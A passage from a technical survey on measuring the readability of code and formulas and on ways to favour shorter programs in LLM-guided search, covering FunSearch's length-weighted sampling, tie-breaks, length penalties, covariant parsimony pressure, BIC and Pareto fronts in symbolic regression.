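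Repetition causes the opposite error, because the measures count every repeat in full. Feitelson compared two versions of an image filter. One checked each of a pixel's eight neighbours in turn, and had 49 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 18. The other avoided the repetition by first copying the image into a larger one with a blank border, and had 33 lines and a complexity of 13. Readers rated the longer version easier and needed less time for it. In eye tracking with 20 students, each repeated block got about 40% less attention than the one before it, which may explain the result.

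Feitelson proposes discounting repeats, so that the first copy of a block counts fully, the second counts 0.6, the third 0.36, and so on. With this discount, the ten `if` lines in the long bin-packing function count as about 2.5 lines, and the five in the short one count as about 2.3. On this view, deleting the idle cases reduces reading effort by only about 7%, whereas Halstead effort implies a reduction of half.

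That is probably too pessimistic, because legibility includes working out why a program works. A reader can skim ten similar lines quickly, but has to look at each one to discover that half of them never matter. Most experiments test only whether readers can tell what the code outputs. Muñoz Barón and colleagues mention an exception based on students' answers in a Java exam, in which cyclomatic complexity correlated with how well students traced code by hand, but not with how well they explained its purpose in plain English.

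Brain imaging offers some support for counting size and vocabulary. Peitek, Apel and colleagues (2021), in *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, scanned 19 people as they read short programs and compared their brain activity with 41 measures of the code. They concluded that text length drives attention, while vocabulary size (Halstead's distinct operators and operands) burdens working memory. They also found that complexity measures explain comprehension only to a limited degree.

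### Formulas and small models

Formulas should be an easier case, because they have no comments or libraries and few names. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) collected 2,672 answers from 334 people to survey questions on 1,000 randomly generated formulas. Half the questions asked for a formula's approximate output or its graph. The others asked how the formula behaves as one variable changes, for instance whether it stays within bounds.

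The team multiplied the share of correct answers by the respondents' confidence, and fitted this to four features of the formula:

interpretability (%) = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5nₒ − 3.4nₙ − 4.5n𝒸

Here ℓ is the number of symbols, nₒ is the number of operations, nₙ is the number of operations other than + − × ÷ (such as sine or square root), and n𝒸 is the number of times one of those is applied directly to another. By this formula, sin(cos(x)) has only three symbols but scores about 66%. A plain sum scores that low only when it reaches 15 terms and 29 symbols, so symbol count alone would make sin(cos(x)) look far simpler than a sum with the same score.

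The exact weights are less reliable than their order. The fit used only 73 data points, each an average of at least ten answers, and explained about half of the variation. The symbol count includes operations, so the fit can't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

For models with branches, the number of operations a reader must trace depends on the input. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out by hand what a small decision tree, logistic regression or neural network would output, and then what it would output after a small change to the input. People took longer and made more mistakes as the number of operations on the path increased. The task became too hard with the largest networks, even though these had only three hidden units.

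This count depends on the input as well as the code. One of their decision trees needed 17 operations for one input and 32 for another. In the long bin-packing function, a gap of 1 takes one comparison, while an empty bin takes ten. An evaluator already runs every candidate, so it could record this count with little extra computation.

People who can calculate a model's output by hand may still not notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants saw models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they had and whether their workings were visible. Participants predicted the output best when the model was visible and had few inputs. But seeing the workings made them worse at catching the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too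 much to take in.

### Which measures are defensible

For code, the best-supported choice is a plain measure of size, either the number of non-comment lines after automatic formatting or Halstead volume. *Back to the Future* notes that a small model that uses only lines, volume and entropy (roughly, how varied the symbols are) is competitive at predicting readability ratings. The number of syntax-tree nodes has less direct evidence to support it, but it measures nearly the same thing as Halstead's totals and is harder to game with formatting.

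Cyclomatic and cognitive complexity add little to these, and cyclomatic complexity would push a search away from the repetitive series of `if` statements that people find fairly easy to read. Halstead effort ordered the three bin-packing versions sensibly, but a search could lower it by varying constants that have no effect. Using effort with a size measure would be safer than using it alone.

Any measure should cover everything the search is allowed to write, including lists of constants and helper functions. Otherwise the complexity will move into whatever is left unmeasured.

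The evidence mostly covers functions of about 10 to 70 lines. Within that range, a large difference in size probably means a real difference in how easily the average reader can follow the code, but a difference of one or two lines means very little. Below ten lines, naming and familiar patterns can easily matter more than size, as with the four-statement FunSearch rule that Herrmann and Pallez gave up trying to interpret. The studies offer almost no guidance for programs of several hundred lines, the size AlphaEvolve works with.

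Counting symbols is a reasonable way to measure the complexity of formulas that have up to about 30 symbols and use only basic arithmetic. If the formulas also use functions like sine or square root, each function should count several times as much as an arithmetic symbol, and even more when functions are nested.

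## Choosing the shorter of equally good programs

The mildest form of parsimony pressure compares length only among programs with equal scores. In bin packing, it would favour the six-case rule over the eleven-case rule because they pack every item identically, but it would never favour a shorter rule that used an extra bin. FunSearch uses a weak version of this approach.

### How FunSearch picks its examples

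FunSearch uses program length only when picking the two programs to show the model next. Each island puts programs in the same cluster if their scores match on every test input. Two bin-packing rules that use the same number of bins on average are therefore in different clusters if they use different numbers on any instance.

FunSearch first draws a cluster with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the cluster's score and T is a temperature. Romera-Paredes and colleagues start T at 0.1, lower it steadily towards zero as the island fills, and reset it to 0.1 after every 30,000 programs. If the score is the size of a collection of vectors, one extra vector makes a cluster about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely to be drawn, even at T = 0.1, the highest temperature.

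FunSearch then draws one program from that cluster. If L is a program's length in characters, and Lₘᵢₙ and Lₘₐₓ are the shortest and longest lengths in the cluster, then:

probability ∝ exp(−(L − Lₘᵢₙ) / Lₘₐₓ)

For programs of 200, 400 and 800 characters, the exponents are 0, −0.25 and −0.75, which gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.35 and 0.21. The exponent never goes below −1, so the shortest program is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be drawn as the longest. This is far smaller than the factor of 22,000 for a single vector.

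This formula comes from FunSearch's released Python code. The pseudocode in the paper's supplement has a sign error. It negates the lengths before dividing by the largest negated value, which is also negative, so the signs cancel and the sampling favors longer programs. An implementation that followed the pseudocode exactly would draw the 800-character program 84% of the time.

FunSearch would put all three versions of the bin-packing rule from the previous section in one cluster. The table shows how often it would draw each one if the cluster held only these three, compared with always choosing the shortest.

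| Version | Characters, with spaces | FunSearch | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven cases | about 430 | 22% | 0% |
| Six cases | about 260 | 32% | 0% |
| One line | about 110 | 46% | 100% |

Both rules favour the one-line version, which is probably harder to read than the six-case one. Counting syntax-tree nodes would keep the same order but shrink the one-line version's lead. FunSearch's count also includes the function's header and written description, which weakens the preference for shorter programs. If all three programs shared a 300-character description, their chances of being chosen would be 41%, 33% and 26%.

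### Why the preference is weak

FunSearch can draw mostly long programs from a cluster when they greatly outnumber the short ones. Suppose a cluster holds one short program and 50 padded versions, each twice as long. The short one is 1.65 times as likely to be drawn as any single padded version, but FunSearch still draws it only about 3% of the time. If the counting argument for bloat holds, large clusters could easily have a similar mix of programs.

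The preference for shorter programs also disappears when FunSearch restarts its weaker islands. If several programs tie for best on the surviving island, Romera-Paredes and colleagues restart from the oldest. The released code does this by replacing an island's recorded best program only when a new one scores strictly higher. A shorter program that later equals the record can appear in prompts, but it can't seed a restarted island. Breaking these ties by length instead would be a simple change and wouldn't lower the chosen program's score.

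A record-breaking program usually hasn't been compared with any other program on length. If no other program has the same scores, it starts a new cluster, and FunSearch always draws it when it picks that cluster. The preference for shorter programs can help only if the search continues and the model happens to write a shorter program with the same scores. The prompt doesn't encourage this, because it labels the function to be written as an "improved version" of the last one.

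How much the length preference helps in practice is unknown. Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested several parts of FunSearch, including the skeleton and the islands, by removing them one at a time, but did not test the length preference this way.

### A later system that kept the rule

Weindel and Heckel (2025), in *LLM-Guided Search for Deletion-Correcting Codes*, used a modified FunSearch to build large sets of bit strings that can still be told apart after some bits are lost. They kept FunSearch's preference for shorter functions, mainly because short functions often need less computation, though they note that this isn't always true.

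Their results show that clutter can survive the preference. The first function that reached the best possible score in one of their runs contains this expression:

```python
len([j for j in ["1"] * 3])
```

One of Weindel and Heckel's functions builds a list of three items and counts them, which always gives 3. Another tests for a character that can never occur in its input, and ends with a remainder operation that never changes the result. Both functions came from searches whose prompts also asked the model to keep the code short. Weindel and Heckel didn't run the search without the length preference, so the clutter might have been worse without it.

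They also added a step that removes duplicates. When a new function has the same scores as a stored one, the system compares the priorities the two functions assign to every bit string and discards the new function if they all match. Without this step, about 20% of stored functions were duplicates, and prompts sometimes contained two versions of the same function. In one comparison, the search with deduplication needed fewer candidates to find an optimal function. This is weak evidence, because only two of three runs with identical settings found an optimal function.

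Deduplication keeps padded copies from accumulating in a cluster, which should help short programs. But it always discards the newer copy, so a shorter version of a stored function can never replace the original. Keeping the shorter of the two would fix this.

The check also misses some important duplicates. The three bin-packing versions always choose the same bin but give the bins different values, so comparing values would count them as three distinct programs. Comparing the bins they choose would identify them as duplicates.

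Other versions of FunSearch may not use length at all. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) describes a reimplementation for working mathematicians that samples programs at random from an island, weighted by score.

### Always taking the shorter one

Genetic programming has a stricter version of the rule, called lexicographic parsimony pressure. Many genetic programming systems choose parents by tournament, drawing a few programs at random and keeping the one with the highest score. With lexicographic parsimony pressure, the smallest program wins any tie. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match.

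In *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, Luke and Panait (2002) found in two experiments that choosing the shorter of equally good programs reduced program size while keeping scores good, particularly when combined with a cap on tree depth. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't require deciding how much score to give up for a shorter program.

Breaking tournament ties by size favors short programs much more strongly than FunSearch's method does. The smallest of seven tied programs always wins a tournament, whereas the shortest of seven programs in a FunSearch cluster has at most a 31% chance of being drawn, even if the other six are much longer.

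de Lima, Carvalho and colleagues (2022), in *Lexi2*, added the same tie-break to lexicase selection. Lexicase goes through the test cases in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on each one. If several programs are left at the end, it normally picks one at random, and *Lexi2* uses size to decide instead. Programs that remain tied after every test case have the same score on all of them, just like the programs in a FunSearch cluster. So this tie-break could replace FunSearch's weighted draw without changing anything else.

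A strict rule can also hinder progress. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (Koetzing, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem in genetic programming theory. Some improvements need two additions, and the first doesn't raise the score by itself. For example, a bin-packing rule might need one addition to calculate the average item size and another to use it when choosing a bin. After the first addition, the program is longer but scores the same, so it loses every tie to its parent.

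This is probably less of a problem with a language model, which can write both steps in a single edit, but it could still matter for larger changes that the model makes over several edits. FunSearch's soft preference is safer here, because the longer program stays in the database and still gets drawn fairly often.

### When scores tie

Neither rule has any effect unless programs tie. How often they tie depends mostly on the score, and ties are common when it is a small whole number. In one problem from Ellenberg and colleagues, the goal was to place as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Five of their eight runs with Llama 3.3 70B finished with the same best score of 88 points. Ties between programs within a run are presumably even more common.

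Accidental ties are rarer when scores are larger numbers. A bin-packing program might use around 2,000 bins for 5,000 items, so two programs that behave differently will probably differ by at least one bin on some instance. The remaining ties are mostly between programs that make the same choices. Choosing the shorter program is ideal in these cases, because the longer program's extra code has no effect on those instances.

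Ties are least common when scores are continuous. If the score is the error of a fitted formula, changing a constant from 0.98 to 0.981 will almost always change the score slightly. Language models change constants often, so a FunSearch-style database could end up with a separate cluster for nearly every program, and the preference for shorter programs would almost never apply.

Mathematically equivalent programs can get different scores because computers round decimals. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A simplification that only changes the order of the additions can therefore put a program in a different cluster from its parent.

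The number of test inputs also affects how often the search draws short functions. Weindel and Heckel scored functions on six lengths of bit string, and also tried using only the longest to save computing time. Using one length gave fewer, larger clusters, so the search drew short functions more often, but the prompts became less varied. The search also produced functions hard-coded for that length, which crashed on the others.

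On a single test input, a hard-coded function can tie with a general one and may well be shorter. A preference for shorter programs would then favour the less useful one. With more test inputs, ties are rarer, but tied programs are more likely to do the same thing.

### Treating nearly equal scores as equal

A search with continuous scores has to treat some unequal scores as ties, so the shorter program it chooses may score worse than the longer one.

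Rounding is the simplest option. If a search rounds scores to the nearest 0.01, then 0.8312 and 0.8349 both become 0.83, and the shorter program wins. This loses at most 0.01 in score, because a program with a higher rounded score always beats one with a lower rounded score. The rounding boundaries are arbitrary, though. The scores 0.8349 and 0.8351 are much closer together than the first pair, but they don't tie because they round to 0.83 and 0.84.

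Rounding can also block a series of small improvements. Suppose a program scores 0.830, and each of three edits adds a line and raises the score by 0.004. Together the edits would raise the score to 0.842, which rounds to 0.84. But the first edit raises it only to 0.834, which still rounds to 0.83, so under a strict rule the longer program loses to its parent and the series ends.

Even with rounding, ties can be rare in a FunSearch-style database, because programs must match on every test input. If two similar programs have an independent 90% chance of rounding to the same score on each of 20 inputs, they will match on all 20 only about 12% of the time. Clustering programs by their rounded average score would produce far more ties, but it would also group programs that do well on different inputs.

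Genetic programming also uses buckets. It sorts the population by score and divides it into a fixed number of buckets of roughly equal size, keeping programs with identical scores together. Programs in the same bucket count as tied. According to the documentation of ECJ, a toolkit for evolutionary computation, no single number of buckets worked well across problems. The best settings its developers found were 25 for symbolic regression, 100 for steering a simulated ant and 250 for two logic problems.

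Symbolic regression probably needed the fewest, and therefore largest, buckets because its continuous scores rarely tie. One of the logic problems, 5-bit parity, has only 32 test cases and so at most 33 possible scores, so using 250 buckets for it is close to using ordinary ties.

Buckets adapt to the scale of the scores, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size, but they don't limit how much score the search can lose by choosing a shorter program. With 1,000 programs and 25 buckets, the top bucket holds about 40 programs. If only three of them are good, the shortest may score far below the best and still be chosen.

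A tolerance avoids fixed boundaries by treating two programs as tied if their scores differ by no more than a set amount. However, small losses can add up. Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and the search replaces its current program whenever it finds a shorter one within that distance. Ten replacements could each lose the permitted 0.5, lowering the score from 100 to 95. Measuring the distance from the best score found so far, rather than from the current program's score, limits the total loss to 0.5. The same kind of tolerance can also be used to pick the final program after the search ends.

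The step or tolerance should be about as large as a meaningless difference in score. One way to estimate this is to score several good programs on new instances and see how much the differences between their scores change. In runs like the EvoTrace contest searches that did worse on held-out tests, accepting a slightly lower search score for a shorter program may not lower the score on new instances.

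## Length limits, penalties and instructions to be brief

Tie-breaks affect only programs with equal or nearly equal scores. A search can also steer every candidate toward short, simple code by penalizing length, rejecting long programs, asking the model to write short ones, or having a second model grade their simplicity. All of these methods can lead to programs that score somewhat lower on the task.

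### Charging for each line

The most direct method is to subtract a penalty from the score:

penalised score = score − λ × length

Here λ is how much a line must add to the score to be worth keeping. In the LLM4AD bin-packing demo, best fit has one statement and scores −2088.6. The stored candidate has nine statements, two of which do nothing, and scores −2020.8, so it saves about 68 bins. The table compares both at different values of λ, along with a tidied candidate that omits the two unused statements.

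| λ (bins per statement) | Best fit (1 statement) | Candidate (9) | Tidied candidate (7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2088.6 | −2020.8 | −2020.8 |
| 1 | −2089.6 | −2029.8 | −2027.8 |
| 10 | −2098.6 | −2110.8 | −2090.8 |
| 20 | −2108.6 | −2200.8 | −2160.8 |

At λ = 1, the penalty mainly breaks the tie between the two candidates. At λ = 10, the tidied candidate still beats best fit, but the cluttered one loses to it, so a search that had found only the cluttered version would drop a good idea because of two removable lines. At λ = 20, best fit beats both candidates because it is six statements shorter than the tidied one, even though it uses 68 more bins.

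A per-line penalty λ that works for bin packing can fail badly on other problems, because scores come in different units. On EvoTrace's triangle problem, the programs described earlier scored between about 0.5 and 0.9. With λ = 1, the penalty for a single line would exceed the whole score, and the search would settle on the shortest program that runs. On one of the contest problems, a single edit raised the score by 9,248. With the same λ, that gain would outweigh the penalty for more than 9,000 extra lines, so the penalty would have practically no effect. Genetic programming researchers have seen programs keep growing when λ is too small, and the search converge on tiny programs that do nothing useful when it is too large.

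Rescaling the scores helps, but the amount a line adds to the score also changes during a run. In the ShinkaEvolve run where a 127-line optimiser replaced a three-line placeholder, the score rose by 0.991. A penalty of 0.01 per line would have subtracted 1.24 for the extra 124 lines, so the edit would have lowered the penalised score. Later in a run, when most edits change only a few lines, the same penalty might be about right.

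The effect of λ also depends on how the search picks parents. Under FunSearch's exp(s/T) rule, with λ = 0.01 and T = 0.1, ten extra lines make a program 2.7 times less likely to be drawn. At T = 0.01, they make it 22,000 times less likely. Each extra line lowers the score by 0.01 in both cases, but the search draws programs with lower penalized scores far less often at the lower temperature. Some programs that are good compromises between score and length never have the highest penalized score, whatever the value of λ.

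Little published evidence shows what length penalties achieve in LLM-guided search. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends adding code length or cognitive complexity as a secondary metric when readability matters. It says AlphaEvolve can shrink files by up to 50% without hurting performance, but this is the vendor's best case and the guide gives no typical figure. It also warns that the model will delete comments to lower a character count, and suggests counting syntax-tree nodes or using cyclomatic complexity instead. The reading experiments described earlier support counting nodes better than they support using cyclomatic complexity.

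### Prices that adjust during the run

Genetic programming has a way to set λ automatically. Poli and McPhee (2014), in *Parsimony pressure made easy*, derived it from Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology. Suppose each program's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. Then selection makes the average program longer whenever longer programs tend to score higher, that is, whenever the covariance between length and score is positive. With a penalty, the covariance becomes:

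Cov(length, score − λ × length) = Cov(length, score) − λ × Var(length)

Covariant parsimony pressure subtracts λ × length from each program's score. In every generation, the search recalculates λ from the population as Cov(length, score) / Var(length), which makes the covariance between length and penalized score zero.

Take a population of four programs. The covariance is 17.5 and the variance of the lengths is 125, so λ is 0.14.

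| Lines | Score | Penalty | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 40 | 9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

This λ is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of score against length. A program therefore benefits only if it scores well for its length. The 30-line program moves into first place, and the 40-line program drops from first to third. If parents are drawn in proportion to the penalised scores, their average length is 25 lines, the same as the population average.

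The method works regardless of the units used for scores, because multiplying every score by 1,000 also multiplies λ by 1,000. Poli and McPhee's experiments confirmed that the method controls program size. A variant can make the average size follow a chosen curve, such as a sine wave over 500 generations in one demonstration.

It probably wouldn't work as neatly with a language model, because the derivation assumes that edits leave the average length unchanged. This is true of ordinary crossover, which moves code from one program to another, but language models tend to add code. If each edit adds about 5%, as in the rough EvoTrace estimate, the average will keep rising even if selection has no effect on length. λ would have to be higher to compensate.

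The formula can also give a negative λ. On the travelling salesperson problem, van Stein and colleagues found that more complex programs tended to score worse. Covariant pressure would then reward length to keep the average length from falling. If the goal is short programs, it is better to replace negative values with zero.

*Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) applies the pressure only when overfitting appears to be occurring in symbolic regression, the search for a formula that describes a dataset. The system measures the correlation between scores on the training data and scores on separate validation data. When the correlation indicates overfitting, the system pushes the average formula length down, and otherwise it lets formulas grow. This reduced overfitting on the two real datasets tested.

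The Tarpeian method is cruder. It randomly picks a fixed proportion of the programs that are longer than average and gives them a score of zero without running them. Long programs can still survive if they aren't picked and they score well. In symbolic regression experiments, this made programs shorter, but it improved generalisation on some problems and worsened it on others.

Skipping the evaluation would help when evaluations are slow. If half the candidates are longer than average and the method gives 30% of those a score of zero without evaluating them, the search saves 15% of its evaluations. In LLM-guided search, though, the model has already written those programs, so skipping their evaluation doesn't save the model calls that produced them.

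LLM-guided systems don't seem to have adopted either method. The nearest examples are penalties inside evolved programs. In the matrix multiplication work by Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve wrote a penalty on entries that aren't whole or half numbers, with a weight that rises steadily from zero. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) evolved a rule for choosing parents in symbolic regression. The rule adds a complexity penalty when it picks the second parent, and the penalty's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.5 over the run. Neither penalises the length of the program that the language model writes, but a length penalty could easily use a rising weight too, which would let the search find something that works before length matters much.

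### A price from statistics

When the score measures how well a model predicts data, statistics offers a ready-made price. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is:

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the probability the model gives the data with its best-fitting parameters. Choosing the lowest BIC is the same as choosing the highest ln L − λk with λ = (ln n)/2, so BIC is a weighted penalty on the number of parameters. With 100 data points, an extra parameter lowers the BIC only if it makes the data more than 10 times as likely. With 10,000 data points, it has to make them more than 100 times as likely.

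*Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models* (Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) uses BIC in GeCCo, a system that searches for models of human behaviour, written as Python functions that predict people's choices in a psychology experiment. The prompt contains a description of the task, some participants' data and a template function. The language model writes three candidates, and GeCCo fits their parameters to data from outside the prompt, starting from 20 random points to avoid poor fits. The model with the best BIC so far goes into the next prompt, along with the parameter names already tried. A run has ten rounds.

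Rmus and colleagues compared the winners with the best published models on further held-out data, using language models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. Average BIC on three of the four tasks was:

| Task | Best published model | GeCCo's model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between options with several features | 51.97 | 39.40 |
| Learning from rewards | 85.24 | 77.97 |
| Two-step planning | 437.38 | 432.47 |

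The planning difference was not statistically significant. On the fourth task, which tested working memory, GeCCo's model also did at least as well as the published one.

The penalty may have decided the comparison in the first row. GeCCo's model has one parameter and the published model has four, so their penalties differ by 3 ln n. If each participant made more than about 66 choices, that difference exceeds the whole gap of 12.57, which means the published model predicted the choices slightly better and GeCCo's model won because it was simpler. GeCCo's model is also rather elegant, because a single discount factor moves it between three well-known strategies, including deciding on the most reliable feature alone and giving every feature equal weight.

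But BIC counts only fitted parameters. An 80-line program and an 8-line program get the same penalty if each has three. A constant that the language model writes directly into the code, like 0.98 in the bin-packing function, adds no penalty. A search could therefore lower its BIC by replacing fitted parameters with fixed numbers, if it happened to guess good values.

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. All their programs had the same number of parameters and used the same data, so BIC's penalty term, k ln n, was identical for every program, and BIC would have ranked them by fit alone. They measured simplicity by Halstead effort instead. BIC is still a sensible guard against overfitting when programs differ in how many parameters they fit, but it doesn't measure legibility.

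### Rejecting long programs

A hard limit is simpler than a penalty because the search just discards any program over the limit. The user doesn't have to decide how much to deduct from the score for each line, and the search can't select a very long program for a tiny gain in score.

Hard limits in genetic programming have the known side effect that they can fill the population with programs close to the limit. Many systems replace an oversized child with a copy of its parent, and programs near the limit are the most likely to have oversized children, so they get copied most. Giving oversized programs a score of zero or retrying the edit avoids this.

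A common rule of thumb is to set the limit 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest possible solution. If the nine-line version of the bin-packing function is the smallest readable one, that gives a limit of 14 to 27 lines. The version with five idle cases has 14 lines, so it would pass even at the low end of that range. A hard limit excludes extreme bloat, but it does not favor shorter programs among those that pass.

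A length limit mainly wastes model calls, because candidates that exceed it are rejected. If a fraction p of candidates are too long, the search needs an average of 1/(1 − p) calls for each usable one. Suppose 20% of edits to a short program exceed the limit, but 80% of edits to a program just below it do. The search then needs 1.25 calls per usable candidate early on and 5 later, when improvements are also harder to find. Some of the rejected programs would also have led to good short ones if the search had kept and pruned them.

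Rejecting overlong programs before evaluation can at least save time, because counting lines takes almost none. Evaluating one candidate takes hundreds of seconds on average in LLM-Meta-SR, and Novikov and colleagues consider around 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible in AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve can already test candidates in stages and drop weak ones early, so a length check could run before the first stage.

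A search can also give the model the reason a program failed. Google Cloud says an AlphaEvolve evaluator can return written feedback, which then appears in later prompts, and recommends making it specific and actionable. A message such as "41 lines, limit 30, lines 12–19 never ran" would meet that standard. No published study seems to compare LLM-guided search with and without a hard limit, so it is unknown how often the model would meet the limit after receiving such a message.

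### Asking for short programs

Stating the limit in the prompt takes almost no extra compute and lets the model plan a short program from the start, but the model may not comply.

The only direct evidence, from LLM-Meta-SR, isn't encouraging. The prompt set a limit of 30 lines, but the best programs had median lengths of 36 to 55 lines across eight versions of the experiment, even though the search also selected for short code. Zhang and colleagues say they added the selection step because language models don't always follow length instructions.

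These figures probably understate how well models comply, because they describe only the best-scoring program from each run. If longer programs scored better, those programs would be longer than a typical response. The models, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini, were also small and are now old. A current model may do much better at a single request for 30 lines, but it would still face a conflict if the prompt contained a 45-line program and a request to improve it in no more than 30.

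Instructions without a number are vaguer still, and Weindel and Heckel's cluttered functions came from prompts that asked for short code.

An instruction is more likely to work if the evaluator also enforces it. When Novikov and colleagues prompted AlphaEvolve for matrix multiplication algorithms with near-integer entries, the evaluator also rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the result, so a program that produced other values would usually fail. The equivalent for length is to state a limit in the prompt and also penalise or reject programs that exceed it.

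Fortune (2026) describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, released in March 2026, as a single agent that continually improves one piece of code along a single path. The agent's instructions, in a plain text file called `program.md`, include a simplicity criterion. Under this criterion, the agent should weigh small gains against the complexity they add, and count deleting code as a success if performance is unchanged.

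This differs from a line limit because the agent also decides which changes to keep, in effect setting a new λ for each one. An agent has an advantage over a formula because it can treat ten clear lines more leniently than ten lines of special cases. However, it is also judging its own work, and two runs may apply quite different standards.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch*, an online lesson about the project, says that the criterion prevents bloat over more than 100 iterations. This describes the rule's purpose, not a measured effect. A straightforward test would be to run the agent several times with the criterion and several times without it, then compare the lengths and scores of the final programs.

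### Using a model as the judge

A language model can sometimes detect that a comment is misleading or that five cases in a function never matter, which a count of lines or symbols cannot do. This is why AlphaEvolve has an option to grade simplicity with a separate model call.

It is much less clear how well such grades match human readers' judgement, and there seems to be no direct test on evolved programs. The nearest evidence is from EvoTrace, where a model's labels for edits matched a researcher's about three-quarters of the time. But those labels described what an edit did, which is a more factual question than how simple a program is.

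A grader might share the reward models' bias towards length, particularly if the prompt is about "quality" in general. It might also treat the comments as accurate, so the LLM4AD program could well get a better grade with its misleading comment than without it.

Random error in grading is a bigger problem in a search than in a single review, because the search favors the programs with the highest grades. Suppose a model grades simplicity from 1 to 10 with a typical error of one point. Among 1,000 equally simple programs, the highest grade will be about three points too high. Averaging nine grades per program cuts that error to about one point but takes nine times as many calls. Averaging does not reduce a consistent bias, which the search will exploit just as it exploits a character count.

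Asking the grader to compare a program with its parent may work better than asking for a number. Comparison worked better in De Silva and colleagues' experiments, but their models weren't general-purpose language models, so the result may not carry over. Comparisons are still easy to try, and the search could limit the extra computation by requesting them only for candidates that have already scored well enough to keep.

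## Trading accuracy against complexity in the search for equations

Anyone who uses a length penalty must decide in advance how much an extra line of code has to improve the score. Researchers in symbolic regression, who search for formulas that describe datasets, usually postpone that decision. They keep a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and choose one at the end.

The trade-off between accuracy and complexity matters because a formula with enough terms can pass through every point in a dataset without describing anything beyond it. Formulas are good test cases for this trade-off because their size is easy to count and, in artificial problems, the right answer is known.

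### Dominance and the Pareto front

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and simplicity and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

If program A scores 0.90 with 10 lines, B scores 0.93 with 30, and C scores 0.99 with 50, all three are on the Pareto front, because each longer program also scores higher. A fourth program with 40 lines and a score of 0.92 would not be on the front, because B is shorter and scores higher.

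A single penalty can never select B. The table shows the score minus λ × lines for three values of λ:

| λ | A (10 lines) | B (30 lines) | C (50 lines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.890 | 0.900 | 0.940 |
| 0.00225 | 0.8775 | 0.8625 | 0.8775 |
| 0.004 | 0.860 | 0.810 | 0.790 |

B is 20 lines longer than A and scores only 0.03 higher, so it beats A only if the penalty per line, λ, is below 0.0015. C is 20 lines longer than B and scores 0.06 higher, so B beats C only if λ is above 0.003. No value of λ makes B the best of the three. On a plot of score against length, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and a weighted penalty can't select a program in that position. B would need a score of 0.945 to reach the line.

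B can be worth keeping even though it is never the best choice under a fixed penalty per line. People don't always give every extra line the same weight, and someone who can follow 30 lines but gets lost at 50 would want B. Keeping B may also help the search, because the next edit to it might produce a program with 32 lines and a score of 0.98.

A front needs a complexity measure, and it can use more than one. *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies* (2026), which looks for formulas for managing stock, defines two fronts over the same candidates. One uses the number of separately fitted parameters. The other uses the size of the formula with every reusable piece written out in full, so a candidate can't look simpler by defining a long expression once and referring to it by name.

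### Keeping the front during the search

The simplest method is to record the best formula found at each complexity. PySR, an open-source tool that evolves formulas without a language model, works this way. *Symbolic Regression Diagnostics of 1D Lyman Alpha Forest Emulator* (2026) explains that PySR keeps a formula only if its loss (error on the data) is lower than that of every simpler formula. Some complexities therefore have no entry.

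According to PySR's *API Reference*, by default every operator, variable and constant adds 1 to a formula's complexity, the limit is 30, and there is no fixed penalty on complexity. The tool tracks how common each complexity is in the population and uses this to steer the search toward formulas of all sizes. It also copies formulas from its record of the best back into the populations, where they replace about 6% of the members. A good short formula that selection has dropped can therefore become a parent again.

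The other common method is non-dominated sorting, which determines which formulas survive each generation. *EvoMO-SR* (Rossetti, Bäck and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a language model. The system keeps ten formulas and prompts the model to write ten more, each by refining or replacing an existing one. It pools all twenty and finds the Pareto front, then sets those formulas aside and finds the front of the remainder, and so on. It fills the next generation with whole fronts, in order, until it has ten formulas. If the last front doesn't fit, the system gives priority to formulas with few close neighbours on that front, which keeps a spread of sizes.

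Rossetti and colleagues also ran the system with selection on error alone. The test problems were two oscillators, for which the system had to find a formula for acceleration. They repeated the comparison with and without another feature, which stores fragments of earlier formulas and suggests them to the model. Each entry in the table shows the result of selecting on error alone, followed by the result of selecting on both error and size:

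| Problem | Fragments suggested | Nodes in final formula | Error within the training range | Error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator 1 | No | 121.6 → 60.2 | 0.0000043 → 0.000014 | 0.023 → 0.021 |
| Oscillator 1 | Yes | 112.4 → 86.8 | 0.0000038 → 0.0000048 | 0.017 → 0.021 |
| Oscillator 2 | No | 171.0 → 94.0 | 0.0000014 → 0.000020 | 0.013 → 0.0038 |
| Oscillator 2 | Yes | 214.8 → 105.6 | 0.0000050 → 0.0000085 | 0.0027 → 0.0016 |

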